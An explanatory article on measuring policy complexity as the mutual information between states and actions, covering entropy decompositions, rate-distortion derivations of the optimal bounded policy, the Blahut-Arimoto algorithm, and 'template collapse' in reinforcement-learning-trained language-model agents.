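# Policy complexity as mutual information between states and actions

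## What does it mean to measure a policy's complexity in bits?

A policy specifies how likely an agent is to take each available action in each situation. The agent can be a person pressing keys in an experiment, a mouse, a robot or a trained neural network. Policy complexity is the average number of bits of information that each action carries about the situation in which the agent takes it. An agent that behaves the same way in every situation has zero policy complexity, and complexity rises as behaviour depends more closely on the situation. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

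Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have reason to measure policy complexity because some arguments about how trained systems go wrong rely on the idea that training favours simple objectives. On this view, many objectives could produce the behaviour that training rewards, and training tends to find one that is easy to specify, which may not be the intended one. Nobody can observe an objective directly, but researchers can estimate policy complexity from a record of which action a system took in which situation. A low value means that the policy is simple in the sense that the situation gives little information about the action. This does not imply that the policy has a short description or that the objective behind it is simple.

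### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) uses a version of the game Frozen Lake in which a learning agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid, looking for a goal and avoiding holes. The square the agent occupies is its *state*, written s. It has four *actions*, written a: up, down, left and right. The agent receives a *reward* of −1 for each step, −10 for falling into a hole and +10 for reaching the goal. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action. This kind of set-up is called a Markov decision process.

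The policy is then a table of probabilities π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. For each square, the four probabilities add up to one. A deterministic policy always makes the same move in a given square, while a stochastic policy chooses randomly between moves in at least one square. Reinforcement learning normally looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Tishby and Polani point out in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* that this standard framework doesn't account for how much processing the agent needs to carry out the policy.

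The analyst partly decides what counts as the state. In Frozen Lake, the obvious choice is the agent's square. For a robot, one analyst might define the state as position and another as position and battery charge. They could get different figures for the same behaviour, because policy complexity measures how much actions depend on the state as described by S.

### Entropy and mutual information

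The measure rests on two ideas from the theory that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set out. *Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty. If a random quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the base-two logarithm makes the unit a bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which one occurred. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone can guess the result and usually be right. With n possible outcomes, entropy runs from zero, when the result is certain, to log₂ n, when all of them are equally likely.

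*Mutual information* measures how far learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write H(X|Y) for the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about X that remains on average after one learns Y. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by exactly as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. A policy's complexity can therefore be measured by how much the state reveals about the action or by how much the action reveals about the state.

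### From the formula to a number

For a policy, the two quantities are the state S and the action A. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, write their mutual information in the form that most of this literature uses:

I(S;A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / P(a)]

Here P(s) is how often the agent is in state s. P(a) is the marginal action distribution, or how often the agent takes action a across all states: P(a) = Σₛ P(s) π(a|s). The logarithm can be base two, which gives bits, or natural, which gives nats, as in Gershman and Lai's figures. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

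The ratio inside the logarithm compares how likely the agent is to take an action in this state with how likely it is to take that action in general. The logarithm is positive if the action is more likely in this state than usual, negative if it is less likely, and zero if the state makes no difference, since the ratio is then 1. For a single decision, this logarithm is called the policy cost. Its average over the agent's actions in one state is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is never negative. Policy complexity is therefore how far the agent's behaviour in each state lies from its average behaviour, averaged over states according to how often each comes up.

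Tishby and Polani describe the same divergence as a difference in code length. Suppose we record the agent's actions in as few bits as possible. A code based only on the overall frequencies of the actions needs some average number of bits per action. A code that also uses the state needs no more than that, because the state can help predict the action. Policy complexity is the average number of bits per action saved by using the state.

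Suppose an agent faces four equally likely states and has a different fixed action for each. Each action then has an overall frequency of one quarter, so every decision contributes log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits, and the policy complexity is 2 bits. Someone who knows only the overall action frequencies needs two binary digits to record each action, while someone who can also see the state needs none, because the state determines the action.

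If an agent faces two equally likely states, each with its own right action, and chooses the right action 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, each action still has an overall frequency of one half. A right choice contributes log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a wrong choice contributes log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.53 bits. An agent that always chose correctly would need 1 bit, so 90% accuracy takes little more than half the information that perfect accuracy does. The relation is far from linear, with 75% accuracy in the same task corresponding to 0.19 bits and 99% to 0.92.

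The measure does not count variation in actions that is unrelated to the state. *Dopaminergic Balance between Reward Maximization and Policy Complexity* (Parush, Tishby and Bergman, 2011) gives an example, again with four equally likely states, but with only two actions. A policy that takes the first action in states one and two, and the second action in states three and four, has a complexity of 1 bit, because the agent has to know only which pair of states it is in. A policy that takes the first action in every state has a complexity of zero. So does a policy that tosses a coin in every state, because its actions may look erratic but don't depend on the state.

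The number of actions also limits a policy's complexity, which can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of that number. Frozen Lake has four actions, so even a policy that follows an intricate route has a complexity of at most 2 bits per decision.

### The policy as a channel

In Shannon's theory, a channel is anything that takes an input and produces an output related to it, possibly with errors. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the examples of a telephone line, the radio link from a spacecraft to Earth, and a disk drive, which stores a message to be read later. A policy is also a channel. Its input is the state, its output is an action, and π(a|s) gives the probability of each output for each input. MacKay's noisy disk drive, which gets one stored bit in ten wrong, has the same table of probabilities as the two-state agent above. If zeros and ones are equally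 common, each output carries 0.53 bits of information about its input.

Because mutual information is symmetric, a policy's complexity also measures how much an observer who sees only the actions can learn about the states. In the example with the two pairs of states, the observer starts with four equally likely states, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the action narrows them to two, which leaves 1 bit, so the action provides 1 bit of information about the state.

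Parush and colleagues apply this to the agent's internal workings. They suppose that the agent holds an internal codeword for the state between perceiving and acting. A standard result in coding theory, which they derive from the Kraft–McMillan inequality, is that a code from which the original can always be recovered cannot have an average length below the entropy of what it encodes. They apply this to the part of the state's entropy that the action resolves, and conclude that I(S;A) is a lower bound on the length of the state representation that the policy requires. An agent may register much more about its surroundings than the policy requires, but the measure omits whatever doesn't show in its actions. For example, identifying one of the 64 squares of Frozen Lake takes 6 bits if all are equally common, but at most 2 of those bits can affect the agent's choice among the four moves.

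In the analogy with a telephone line, the policy is the channel. The agent (or the training process) shapes this channel, whereas a telephone engineer usually has to accept the line as it is and decide what to send over it. If the channel's capacity is limited, the policy has to ignore some differences between states, and it makes sense to ignore those that matter least for reward.

The figure of 0.53 bits per step is a long-run average, not the amount an agent handles at every step. Tishby and Polani concede that theorems about codes typically hold for very long sequences, whereas an agent's run through a task may be short. To close this gap, they suggest imagining either that the run restarts endlessly or that a large number of decision processes share one pool of processing power. They expected either approach to give tight bounds but left the question for later work.

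### How the measure got its name

Shannon's 1948 paper allowed for messages that arrive only approximately. In 1959, Shannon developed this case into rate–distortion theory, which gives the minimum number of bits needed to keep the average error within a given limit. According to *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020), Shannon briefly mentioned a connection with control theory in the 1959 paper, but the theory's relevance to how limited agents choose their actions was not immediately clear.

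From 2001 onwards, Polani and several collaborators developed what they called relevant information, the least information about the state that an agent needs for a single decision to reach a given level of reward. In a 2011 chapter, Tishby and Polani extended the idea from single decisions to the agent's whole future. Their "information-to-go" is broader than policy complexity because it adds up bits over all later steps and counts the information in the environment's responses as well as in the agent's choices.

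The term "policy complexity" appeared in the same year, in a model of the basal ganglia by Parush and colleagues (again including Tishby). The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Parush and colleagues proposed that animals trade off reward against the complexity of their behaviour, and they defined policy complexity as the mutual information between state and action.

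Still and Precup (2012), in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, ask which policy a robot should run when several earn the same return, and choose the one that needs the fewest bits. They treat the action as a lossy summary of the state. When a large group of states shares the same best action, that action is a compressed label for the group, and it doesn't need to carry any information about the individual states as long as the return doesn't fall.

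Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, later brought the definition and the name into the study of human choice. Gershman and Lai, who credit the earlier papers, used the measure to compare people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, applied it to animals making perceptual decisions, and Wu and Sims use it for artificial learners. Gershman and Lai also describe policy complexity as the amount of memory needed to specify the policy, but this interpretation is contestable because the formula measures bits per decision and does not include the length of a stored rule.

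### Quantities that are easy to confuse with it

Several other measures for agents come from information theory, and some have very similar names. *Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) introduced the measure of that name, which gauges how hard a task is by the mutual information between a policy's parameters (a network's weights, say) and the total reward it earns in an episode. Empowerment, studied in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012), measures how much influence an agent can have on its environment. It concerns information passing from the agent's actions to the states that follow, the opposite direction from policy complexity. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on Bayesian reinforcement learning in which the information is about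 an environment the agent does not yet know. That quantity shrinks as the agent learns, whereas an agent that knows its environment perfectly can still have a policy of high complexity.

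## Why does action entropy not measure complexity?

Action entropy, H(A), measures how much an agent's actions vary, and estimating it takes only a record of those actions. High action entropy does not necessarily mean that the policy is complex, because some of the variation may be due to chance rather than to the state. For example, an agent that tosses a coin in every state varies its actions, but its policy has a complexity of zero.

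The formula for policy complexity separates the variety that depends on the state from the variety that doesn't. For a single decision, the policy cost is log₂[π(a|s) / P(a)], which is the same as −log₂ P(a) + log₂ π(a|s). Averaged over many decisions, −log₂ P(a) gives the action entropy H(A), and −log₂ π(a|s) gives the conditional action entropy H(A|S). So I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S), or

H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S)

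Action entropy, H(A), is the sum of I(S;A), the variation in actions that the state accounts for, and H(A|S), the variation due to chance. In reinforcement learning, "policy entropy" usually means H(A|S), not H(A), so "entropy" can refer to either quantity.

### Four policies compared

Suppose there are four equally likely states and four possible actions. The table gives the three quantities, in bits, for four policies.

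| Policy | Action entropy | Conditional action entropy | Policy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action in every state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A uniformly random action in every state | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A distinct action for each state | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A coin flip between two actions, with the pair depending on the state | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the coin-flip policy, the agent chooses between actions one and two when in state one or two, and between actions three and four otherwise. All four actions are equally common overall, so the action entropy is 2 bits. Within any state, two actions are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of randomness. The state accounts for the other bit because it determines which pair the agent chooses from.

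Three of these policies have an action entropy of 2 bits, but their complexities are 0, 1 and 2 bits. Conditional action entropy doesn't measure complexity either, because it is zero both for the agent that always takes the same action and for the agent that takes a different action in each state.

Policy complexity can't exceed the action entropy H(A), so an agent that nearly always takes the same action has low complexity. With n actions, complexity also can't exceed log₂ n − H(A|S), so an agent that acts almost uniformly at random in every state has low complexity too. If the policy is deterministic, H(A|S) is zero and policy complexity equals action entropy.

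The distinction matters when an agent is learning. Suppose an agent starts by acting at random and learns to take a different action in each state. Its conditional action entropy falls from 2 bits to 0, while its complexity rises from 0 to 2 bits. If it instead learned to take the same action in every state, its conditional action entropy would also fall from 2 bits to 0, but its complexity would stay at 0.

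### Rewarding randomness and penalising information

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's ordinary reward. If β is the weight on reward, the bonus in each state is 1/β times the entropy of the agent's action distribution there. Researchers use the bonus mainly because it makes agents explore more and cope better with disturbances. It also discourages finely tuned behaviour, so it looks like a preference for simple policies.

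The bonus is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a default policy that chooses uniformly at random. Write D(p‖q) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. Then, for n actions,

D(π(·|s) ‖ uniform) = log₂ n − H(π(·|s))

Since log₂ n is constant, raising the entropy by one bit lowers the divergence by one bit. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use this to treat the entropy bonus as a special case of a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, start from the same equivalence and ask what happens if the reference policy can change.

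The answer follows from splitting the penalty in two. Let ρ(a) be any default policy that is the same in every state. Inserting the marginal action distribution P(a) into the logarithm gives

average of D(π(·|s) ‖ ρ) = I(S;A) + D(P ‖ ρ)

So the penalty grows with the agent's policy complexity and with any difference between its overall action frequencies P and the default ρ. When the default is uniform over n actions, the second term is log₂ n − H(A), which penalizes the agent for favouring some actions over others, even if it favours them to the same degree in every state. This term disappears only when ρ equals P, which is why *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) obtains a penalty on I(S;A) by choosing the best default instead of fixing it in advance.

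For the four policies in the table, the penalty for departing from a uniform default is 2 bits for the constant action, 0 for random choice, 2 for a distinct action in each state and 1 for the coin flip. An agent that always does the same thing therefore receives the same penalty as one that responds differently to every state, whereas a penalty on I(S;A) is zero for the constant action.

In one task, Grau-Moya and colleagues use a corridor, three squares by twenty, with the goal at the right-hand end. An agent that moves right in every square has zero policy complexity, but it receives the maximum penalty under the uniform default. As β falls towards zero, the entropy bonus makes the agent choose uniformly at random. A penalty on I(S;A) would instead make it ignore its position, but it could still move right every time. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that a uniform default is a poor choice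 whenever some actions are rarely useful, because it encourages the agent to keep taking them. Wu and Sims instead learn the default from the agent's action frequencies.

### Entropy as a gauge of reasoning models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers improve them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token can be treated as an action and the text so far as the state. During training, developers often monitor entropy, usually the average randomness of the next token, which is a form of H(A|S). They often take a steep fall as a warning that the model has stopped exploring.

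This entropy does not reliably predict performance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared its entropy with its test scores. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to +1. For average accuracy over 64 attempts, the correlation was −0.89 on a coding test, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.09 on four of the five mathematics tests. The correlation on the instruction-following test changed to −0.32 when the score was based on whether any of the 64 attempts succeeded.

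Jin and colleagues also used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting level. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems kept improving and overtook that of a model whose entropy had been left to collapse. Entropy closely tracked how varied the model's responses were, and models with lower entropy tended to be more overconfident, but a developer can't infer a model's ability from its entropy.

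A model can also do well with hardly any entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on models of two sizes. One method drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the smaller model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 49% to 61% and the larger model's from 36% to 71%. Given 64 attempts per problem, however, the trained models solved only 86% and 90% of the problems, while the untrained models solved 93% and 95%. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once at each size and used a single family of models, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere, but the result still shows that low entropy and good performance can coexist.

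One problem is that average entropy doesn't distinguish useful variety from confusion. Yu and colleagues found that failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones for all twelve combinations of method and model size. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) similarly notes that a model can keep its token entropy high by choosing at random among plausible words that lead to invalid reasoning. Neither problem directly concerns mutual information. But a model could also produce varied, fluent reasoning that depends little on the question, and its token entropy might still look normal.

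### Template collapse

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found this failure in language-model agents that write some reasoning and then an action at each turn of a task. As training went on, the agents' reasoning stayed varied for any one input but depended less and less on the input. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

They apply the entropy decomposition to reasoning instead of actions: H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X). X is everything in the model's context before it starts reasoning on a given turn, including earlier observations and actions, and Z is the reasoning it then writes. Each term on the right can be high or low, which gives four regimes. Each regime has a counterpart among the four policies above.

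| Regime | Variety for one input, H(Z given X) | Dependence on the input, I(X;Z) | Comparable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High | Coin flip within a pair set by the state |
| Template collapse | High | Low | Uniformly random action |
| Compressed reasoning | Low | High | Distinct action for each state |
| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low | Same action in every state |

I(X;Z) does not measure the agent's policy complexity, because Z includes the model's reasoning but not its action. The model still has the input in its context when it chooses an action, so the action can depend on the state even if the reasoning is boilerplate. And reasoning that varies with the input may always lead to the same action.

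To estimate I(X;Z), Wang and colleagues take each piece of reasoning and compute how likely the model would have been to write exactly that text in response to each prompt in a training batch. In their main experiments, a batch had eight prompts, with sixteen attempts at each. They take the logarithm of the text's probability under its own prompt, subtract the logarithm of its average probability across all the prompts in the batch, and divide the result by the text's length. This score has the same form as the policy cost, with the text in place of the action and the batch average in place of P(a). It is zero if the text would have been equally likely under every prompt.

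A simpler version measures how often a text is most likely under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. Both versions reuse text from training and need no second model.

The scores are useful for comparing runs, but they don't measure mutual information exactly. They depend on which prompts are in the batch and on the model that does the scoring. The batch size also limits how high they can go. A text's own prompt is one of the eight in the average, so the text's probability under that prompt can be at most eight times the average. The score before dividing by length therefore can't exceed 3 bits, however closely the reasoning follows the input.

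In training runs without any remedy, the information score fell well before the agent's success rate did, while the conditional entropy H(Z|X) stayed high. Wang and colleagues then compared runs with different training settings. One version of the information score had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with success, which is only moderate, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Some of the +0.39 correlation is probably due to the inclusion of runs that used Wang and colleagues' own remedy at different strengths, since the remedy tends to raise both the information score and success.

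### Why reasoning stops depending on the input

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its prompt, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all sixteen attempts earn the same reward, this comparison doesn't favor any of them. More generally, they prove that the reward-driven part of the update is at most proportional to the square root of the reward variance, which measures how much rewards differ among attempts at the same prompt.

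Training commonly includes an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Neither depends on the reward, so their part of the update does not weaken when reward variance is low. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward-driven part of the update grew with the variance, while the part due to the bonus and the penalty stayed about the same size. So on prompts with little reward variance, training mostly pushes the model in directions unrelated to solving the task.

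An entropy bonus can make the reasoning depend less on the input. This dependence is measured by I(X;Z), which equals H(Z) − H(Z|X). The bonus directly increases H(Z|X) by making the reasoning more random for each input. If the overall variety H(Z) grows by less than H(Z|X), I(X;Z) falls. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible in practice, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

They tested the explanation on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. They ranked the prompts by reward variance, divided them into quarters and trained a separate agent on each. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the information scores were 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73. Entropy did not follow this trend. The steady fall in the information score is better evidence for the explanation than the lower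 success rates, because almost any theory would predict that an agent learns less when its attempts earn similar rewards.

The proposed remedy is to skip the uninformative prompts. At each step, the training program ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. With a three-billion-parameter model and a standard training algorithm, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on a version of Frozen Lake. Scores barely changed on two mathematics tasks where the model was already above 90%. Across other algorithms and text-only models, the average gain over the four tasks ranged from 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points. Filtering also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41% in one set of Sokoban runs, because there was less text to learn from.

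Filtering did not always help. With a different training algorithm, it lowered success on Frozen Lake by 3 points. Wang and colleagues find that filtering works best when reward variance differs widely between prompts. When the variance is similar across prompts, filtering just discards data. The advantage also disappeared when they made the outcomes of moves in Frozen Lake almost entirely random, because differences in reward then reflected luck more than the quality of the reasoning.

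In some of the results, success and the information score also moved in opposite directions. In one Sokoban experiment, Wang and colleagues kept every prompt but trained the model only on the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the information score dropped from 0.83 to 0.20. In another, they compared several filtering rules by how often a text could be matched to its own prompt. The rule with the highest success rate, 45%, had a matching rate of 36%, below the 54% for training without a filter. A rule that selected prompts by the length of the reasoning had the highest matching rate, 91%, but a success rate of 16%. Reasoning can depend heavily on the input and still be poor. For example, a model that only copied out its prompt would be very easy to match.

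## What is the best policy when state information is limited?

An agent whose actions carry little information about the state has to treat some states alike, which can reduce its reward. Some policies earn more reward than others within the same limit on bits. Rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to find the limits of compression, gives a formula for the best policy for a given limit.

A small matching task shows how the formula works. It has two states, each with one matching action. The agent earns a reward of 1 when its action matches the state and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is the proportion of correct choices. In one version, the two states are equally likely. In the other, a common state comes up 80% of the time and a rare state 20%. The common action matches the common state, and the rare action matches the rare state.

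### From compressing messages to choosing actions

Lossy compression shortens a message by allowing the copy to differ from the original. A compressed photograph, for example, takes up less space because it leaves out some fine detail. In *Rate Distortion Theory*, Cover and Thomas (1991) describe the problem with a source that produces symbols at random, a distortion that measures how bad it is to reproduce one symbol as another, and a rate, which is the number of bits per symbol in the compressed version. The rate-distortion function, R(D), is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below D. The main theorem of the subject is that R(D) equals the smallest mutual information between original and copy, subject to the same limit on average distortion.

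Rate-distortion theory applies to decisions if we treat the state as the original symbol and the action as its copy. Q(s,a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s. The distortion is the reward the agent loses by taking a instead of the best action in s, and the rate is the policy complexity, I(S;A). The action doesn't have to resemble the state, because the theory only requires a distortion for each state-action pair.

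The fit is exact when the agent's choices don't affect which states it meets later, as in the matching task. In tasks with many steps, changing the policy also changes the value of each action and can change how often each state comes up. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that the source and the distortion then both change with the policy.

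In the matching task, the distortion is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct choice. Suppose the rarer state has probability p and the agent is wrong a proportion D of the time, where D is no greater than p. Cover and Thomas show that the least information the agent can use is

I(S;A) = H(p) − H(D)

where H(p) is the entropy of an event that has probability p. The reasoning is short. Policy complexity is the entropy of the state, H(p), minus the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who has seen the action. That person could work out the state by learning whether the action was a mistake, so the remaining uncertainty is at most H(D). It reaches H(D) when both actions are wrong equally often, because then the choice of action gives no clue about whether it was a mistake.

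With equally likely states, H(p) is 1 bit, so a reward of 0.9 again requires 0.53 bits and full reward requires 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, H(p) is 0.72 bits, and the same rewards require only 0.25 and 0.72 bits. An agent in this version can earn 0.8 without using the state, by always taking the action that is right for the common state. The table lists the bits required for several levels of reward and the best policy's accuracy in the rare state.

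| Average reward | Bits, equally likely states | Bits, probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | Accuracy in the rare state (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 96% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 100% |

These figures are lower limits, and a compression scheme can usually approach them only by encoding many symbols together. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of compressing two fair coin flips into one bit. The best code gets a quarter of the flips wrong at a rate of 0.5 bits per flip, whereas the theoretical minimum for that error rate is 0.19 bits per flip. An agent that must act in each state before it sees the next can't encode states together, so it may need more bits than its policy complexity if it stores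 states as digital codewords.

### Deriving the best policy

Let C be the most information that the agent's actions can carry about the state. The problem is to maximise the average reward,

V = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

subject to I(S;A) ≤ C. The probabilities in each state must also add up to one. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns a problem with constraints into one without them by attaching a price to each constraint. If the price of information is 1/β, the quantity to maximise is

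V − (1/β)[I(S;A) − C] + Σₛ λ(s)[Σₐ π(a|s) − 1]

A high β means a small penalty on information relative to reward. The λ(s) are Lagrange multipliers that make the action probabilities in each state add up to one, and they drop out of the final solution. Natural logarithms simplify the algebra, so information is in nats here and β is in nats per unit of reward.

The next step is to find how each part changes when π(a|s) changes slightly. The reward V changes at the rate P(s)Q(s,a). Policy complexity depends on π(a|s) both directly and through the marginal action distribution P(a). The direct effect is P(s){ln[π(a|s)/P(a)] + 1}. The effect through P(a) is −P(s), which cancels the +1 and leaves a total of P(s) ln[π(a|s)/P(a)].

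At the maximum, for any action in use, the changes must balance:

P(s)Q(s,a) − (1/β)P(s) ln[π(a|s)/P(a)] + λ(s) = 0

Dividing by P(s), multiplying by β and rearranging gives

ln[π(a|s)/P(a)] = βQ(s,a) + a term that depends only on s

Taking exponentials of both sides turns the last term into a constant for each state, and the constant must be whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing stars for the optimal values, the best policy is

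π\*(a|s) = P\*(a) exp[βQ(s,a)] / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ P\*(a) exp[βQ(s,a)]

or, leaving out the constant, π\*(a|s) ∝ P\*(a) exp[βQ(s,a)]. The agent starts from its overall action frequencies and, in each state, shifts probability towards the actions that pay well there. The size of the shift depends on β.

Without P\*(a), this would be the softmax rule, which is common in reinforcement learning and makes higher-reward actions exponentially more likely. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, note that the best policy reduces to softmax when P\* is uniform. This happens in the matching task when the states are equally likely. If β = ln 9, or about 2.2, the correct action is nine times as likely as the wrong one, so the agent is right 90% of the time.

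### Solving for the marginal distribution

The formula doesn't yet give the policy, because it depends on the action frequencies P\*, which are themselves the policy averaged over states: P\*(a) = Σₛ P(s) π\*(a|s). A solution is a policy and a set of action frequencies that satisfy both equations. According to *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), these equations have no closed-form solution in general, although the two-state task is simple enough to have one.

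The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto discovered independently in 1972. It starts from a guess at P(a) and alternates between two steps:

1. Hold P(a) fixed and compute the policy, π(a|s) = P(a) exp[βQ(s,a)] / Z(s).
2. Hold the policy fixed and compute its action frequencies, P(a) = Σₛ P(s) π(a|s).

For a fixed P(a), the first step gives the best policy. For a fixed policy, the second step gives the best P(a), because Cover and Thomas prove that the policy's own marginal is the default distribution from which it departs least on average. The objective therefore never gets worse from one step to the next, and the process converges to the optimum.

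In the matching task with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and β = ln 9, suppose the algorithm starts by giving each action a share of 0.5. The first step produces ordinary softmax, with which the agent chooses correctly 90% of the time in both states. The agent then takes the action that matches the rare state 26% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so the second step lowers that action's share to 0.26. Further steps lower it to 0.18, 0.15 and 0.14, and it settles at 0.125. With the final policy, the agent chooses correctly 98.4% of the time in the common state and 56% in the rare state. Its average reward is 0.9, the same as softmax's, but the policy's complexity is 0.25 bits instead of 0.36.

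The starting guess must give some probability to every action that might be useful, because an action that starts at zero probability stays there. The method also needs the reward for every pair of state and action, and *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) warns that it can require a lot of computation. It is fast for small problems. In Krishnamachari's two-symbol examples, it typically reached the limits of the computer's precision within 20 to 50 rounds.

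### When the best policy ignores the state

One round of the algorithm multiplies an action's share by Σₛ P(s) exp[βQ(s,a)] / Z(s). At the solution, this factor must be 1 for every action the agent uses. For an unused action it must be 1 or less, since otherwise giving the action a tiny share would improve the policy. Cover and Thomas derive both conditions from the Kuhn–Tucker theory of constrained optimisation.

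The second condition shows when the agent in the 0.8 and 0.2 version should never take the rare action. If it always takes the common action, Z(s) is exp(β) in the common state and 1 in the rare state, so the factor for the rare action is

0.8 exp(−β) + 0.2 exp(β)

For positive β, this is at most 1 when β is at most ln 4, or about 1.39. In that range, the best policy ignores the state and always takes the common action. Above ln 4, the agent starts to use the rare action, mostly in the rare state.

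As β falls, the policy that makes the best use of limited information approaches its marginal distribution over actions, which may consist of a single action. In this limit, as Genewein and colleagues correctly state, the agent responds in the same way to every state but still chooses what works best on average. Policies with a low β are commonly described as nearly uniform. That is true of ordinary softmax, in which every action becomes equally likely as β approaches zero, but it is not true in general of the optimal policy under limited information.

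At β = 1, for example, ordinary softmax chooses the right action 73% of the time in each state and has a complexity of 0.10 bits. Always taking the common action earns more (0.8 compared with 0.73) and uses no information about the state.

More generally, the same condition implies that if one action has a strictly higher average reward across states than any other, the best policy always takes that action when β is below some positive value. The best policy can be uniform at low β only if the actions' average rewards are tied, as in the equally likely version of the matching task, where either action alone would earn 0.5. Liu and Gershman observe that studies of this kind typically use small action sets and symmetric rewards. In such tasks the marginal may well be uniform, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

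Arumugam and colleagues describe policies as having higher entropy when the information limit is very tight, but this also depends on the task. In the 0.8 and 0.2 version, behaviour is most random at an intermediate level of information. The conditional action entropy H(A|S) is zero for β below ln 4, because the agent always takes the same action. It is 0.29 bits at β = ln 9, and it returns towards zero as β grows and the agent matches its action to every state.

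### The shape of the reward-complexity frontier

Solving the problem for many values of β traces the reward-complexity frontier, the highest average reward at each level of policy complexity. The frontier is concave, so each additional bit raises the reward by less. With probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, raising the reward from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 0.25 bits, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 takes another 0.47.

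The frontier is concave for every such task, which can be proved by mixing policies. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before each decision to choose which of two policies on the frontier to follow. Its average reward is halfway between the rewards of the two policies. An observer who saw both the coin and the action would learn, on average, an amount about the state halfway between the two policies' complexities. An observer who saw only the action couldn't learn more. The mixture therefore gets the halfway reward with at most the halfway complexity, so the frontier can't fall below the straight line between the two points. A biased coin gives the same result for every other point on the line.

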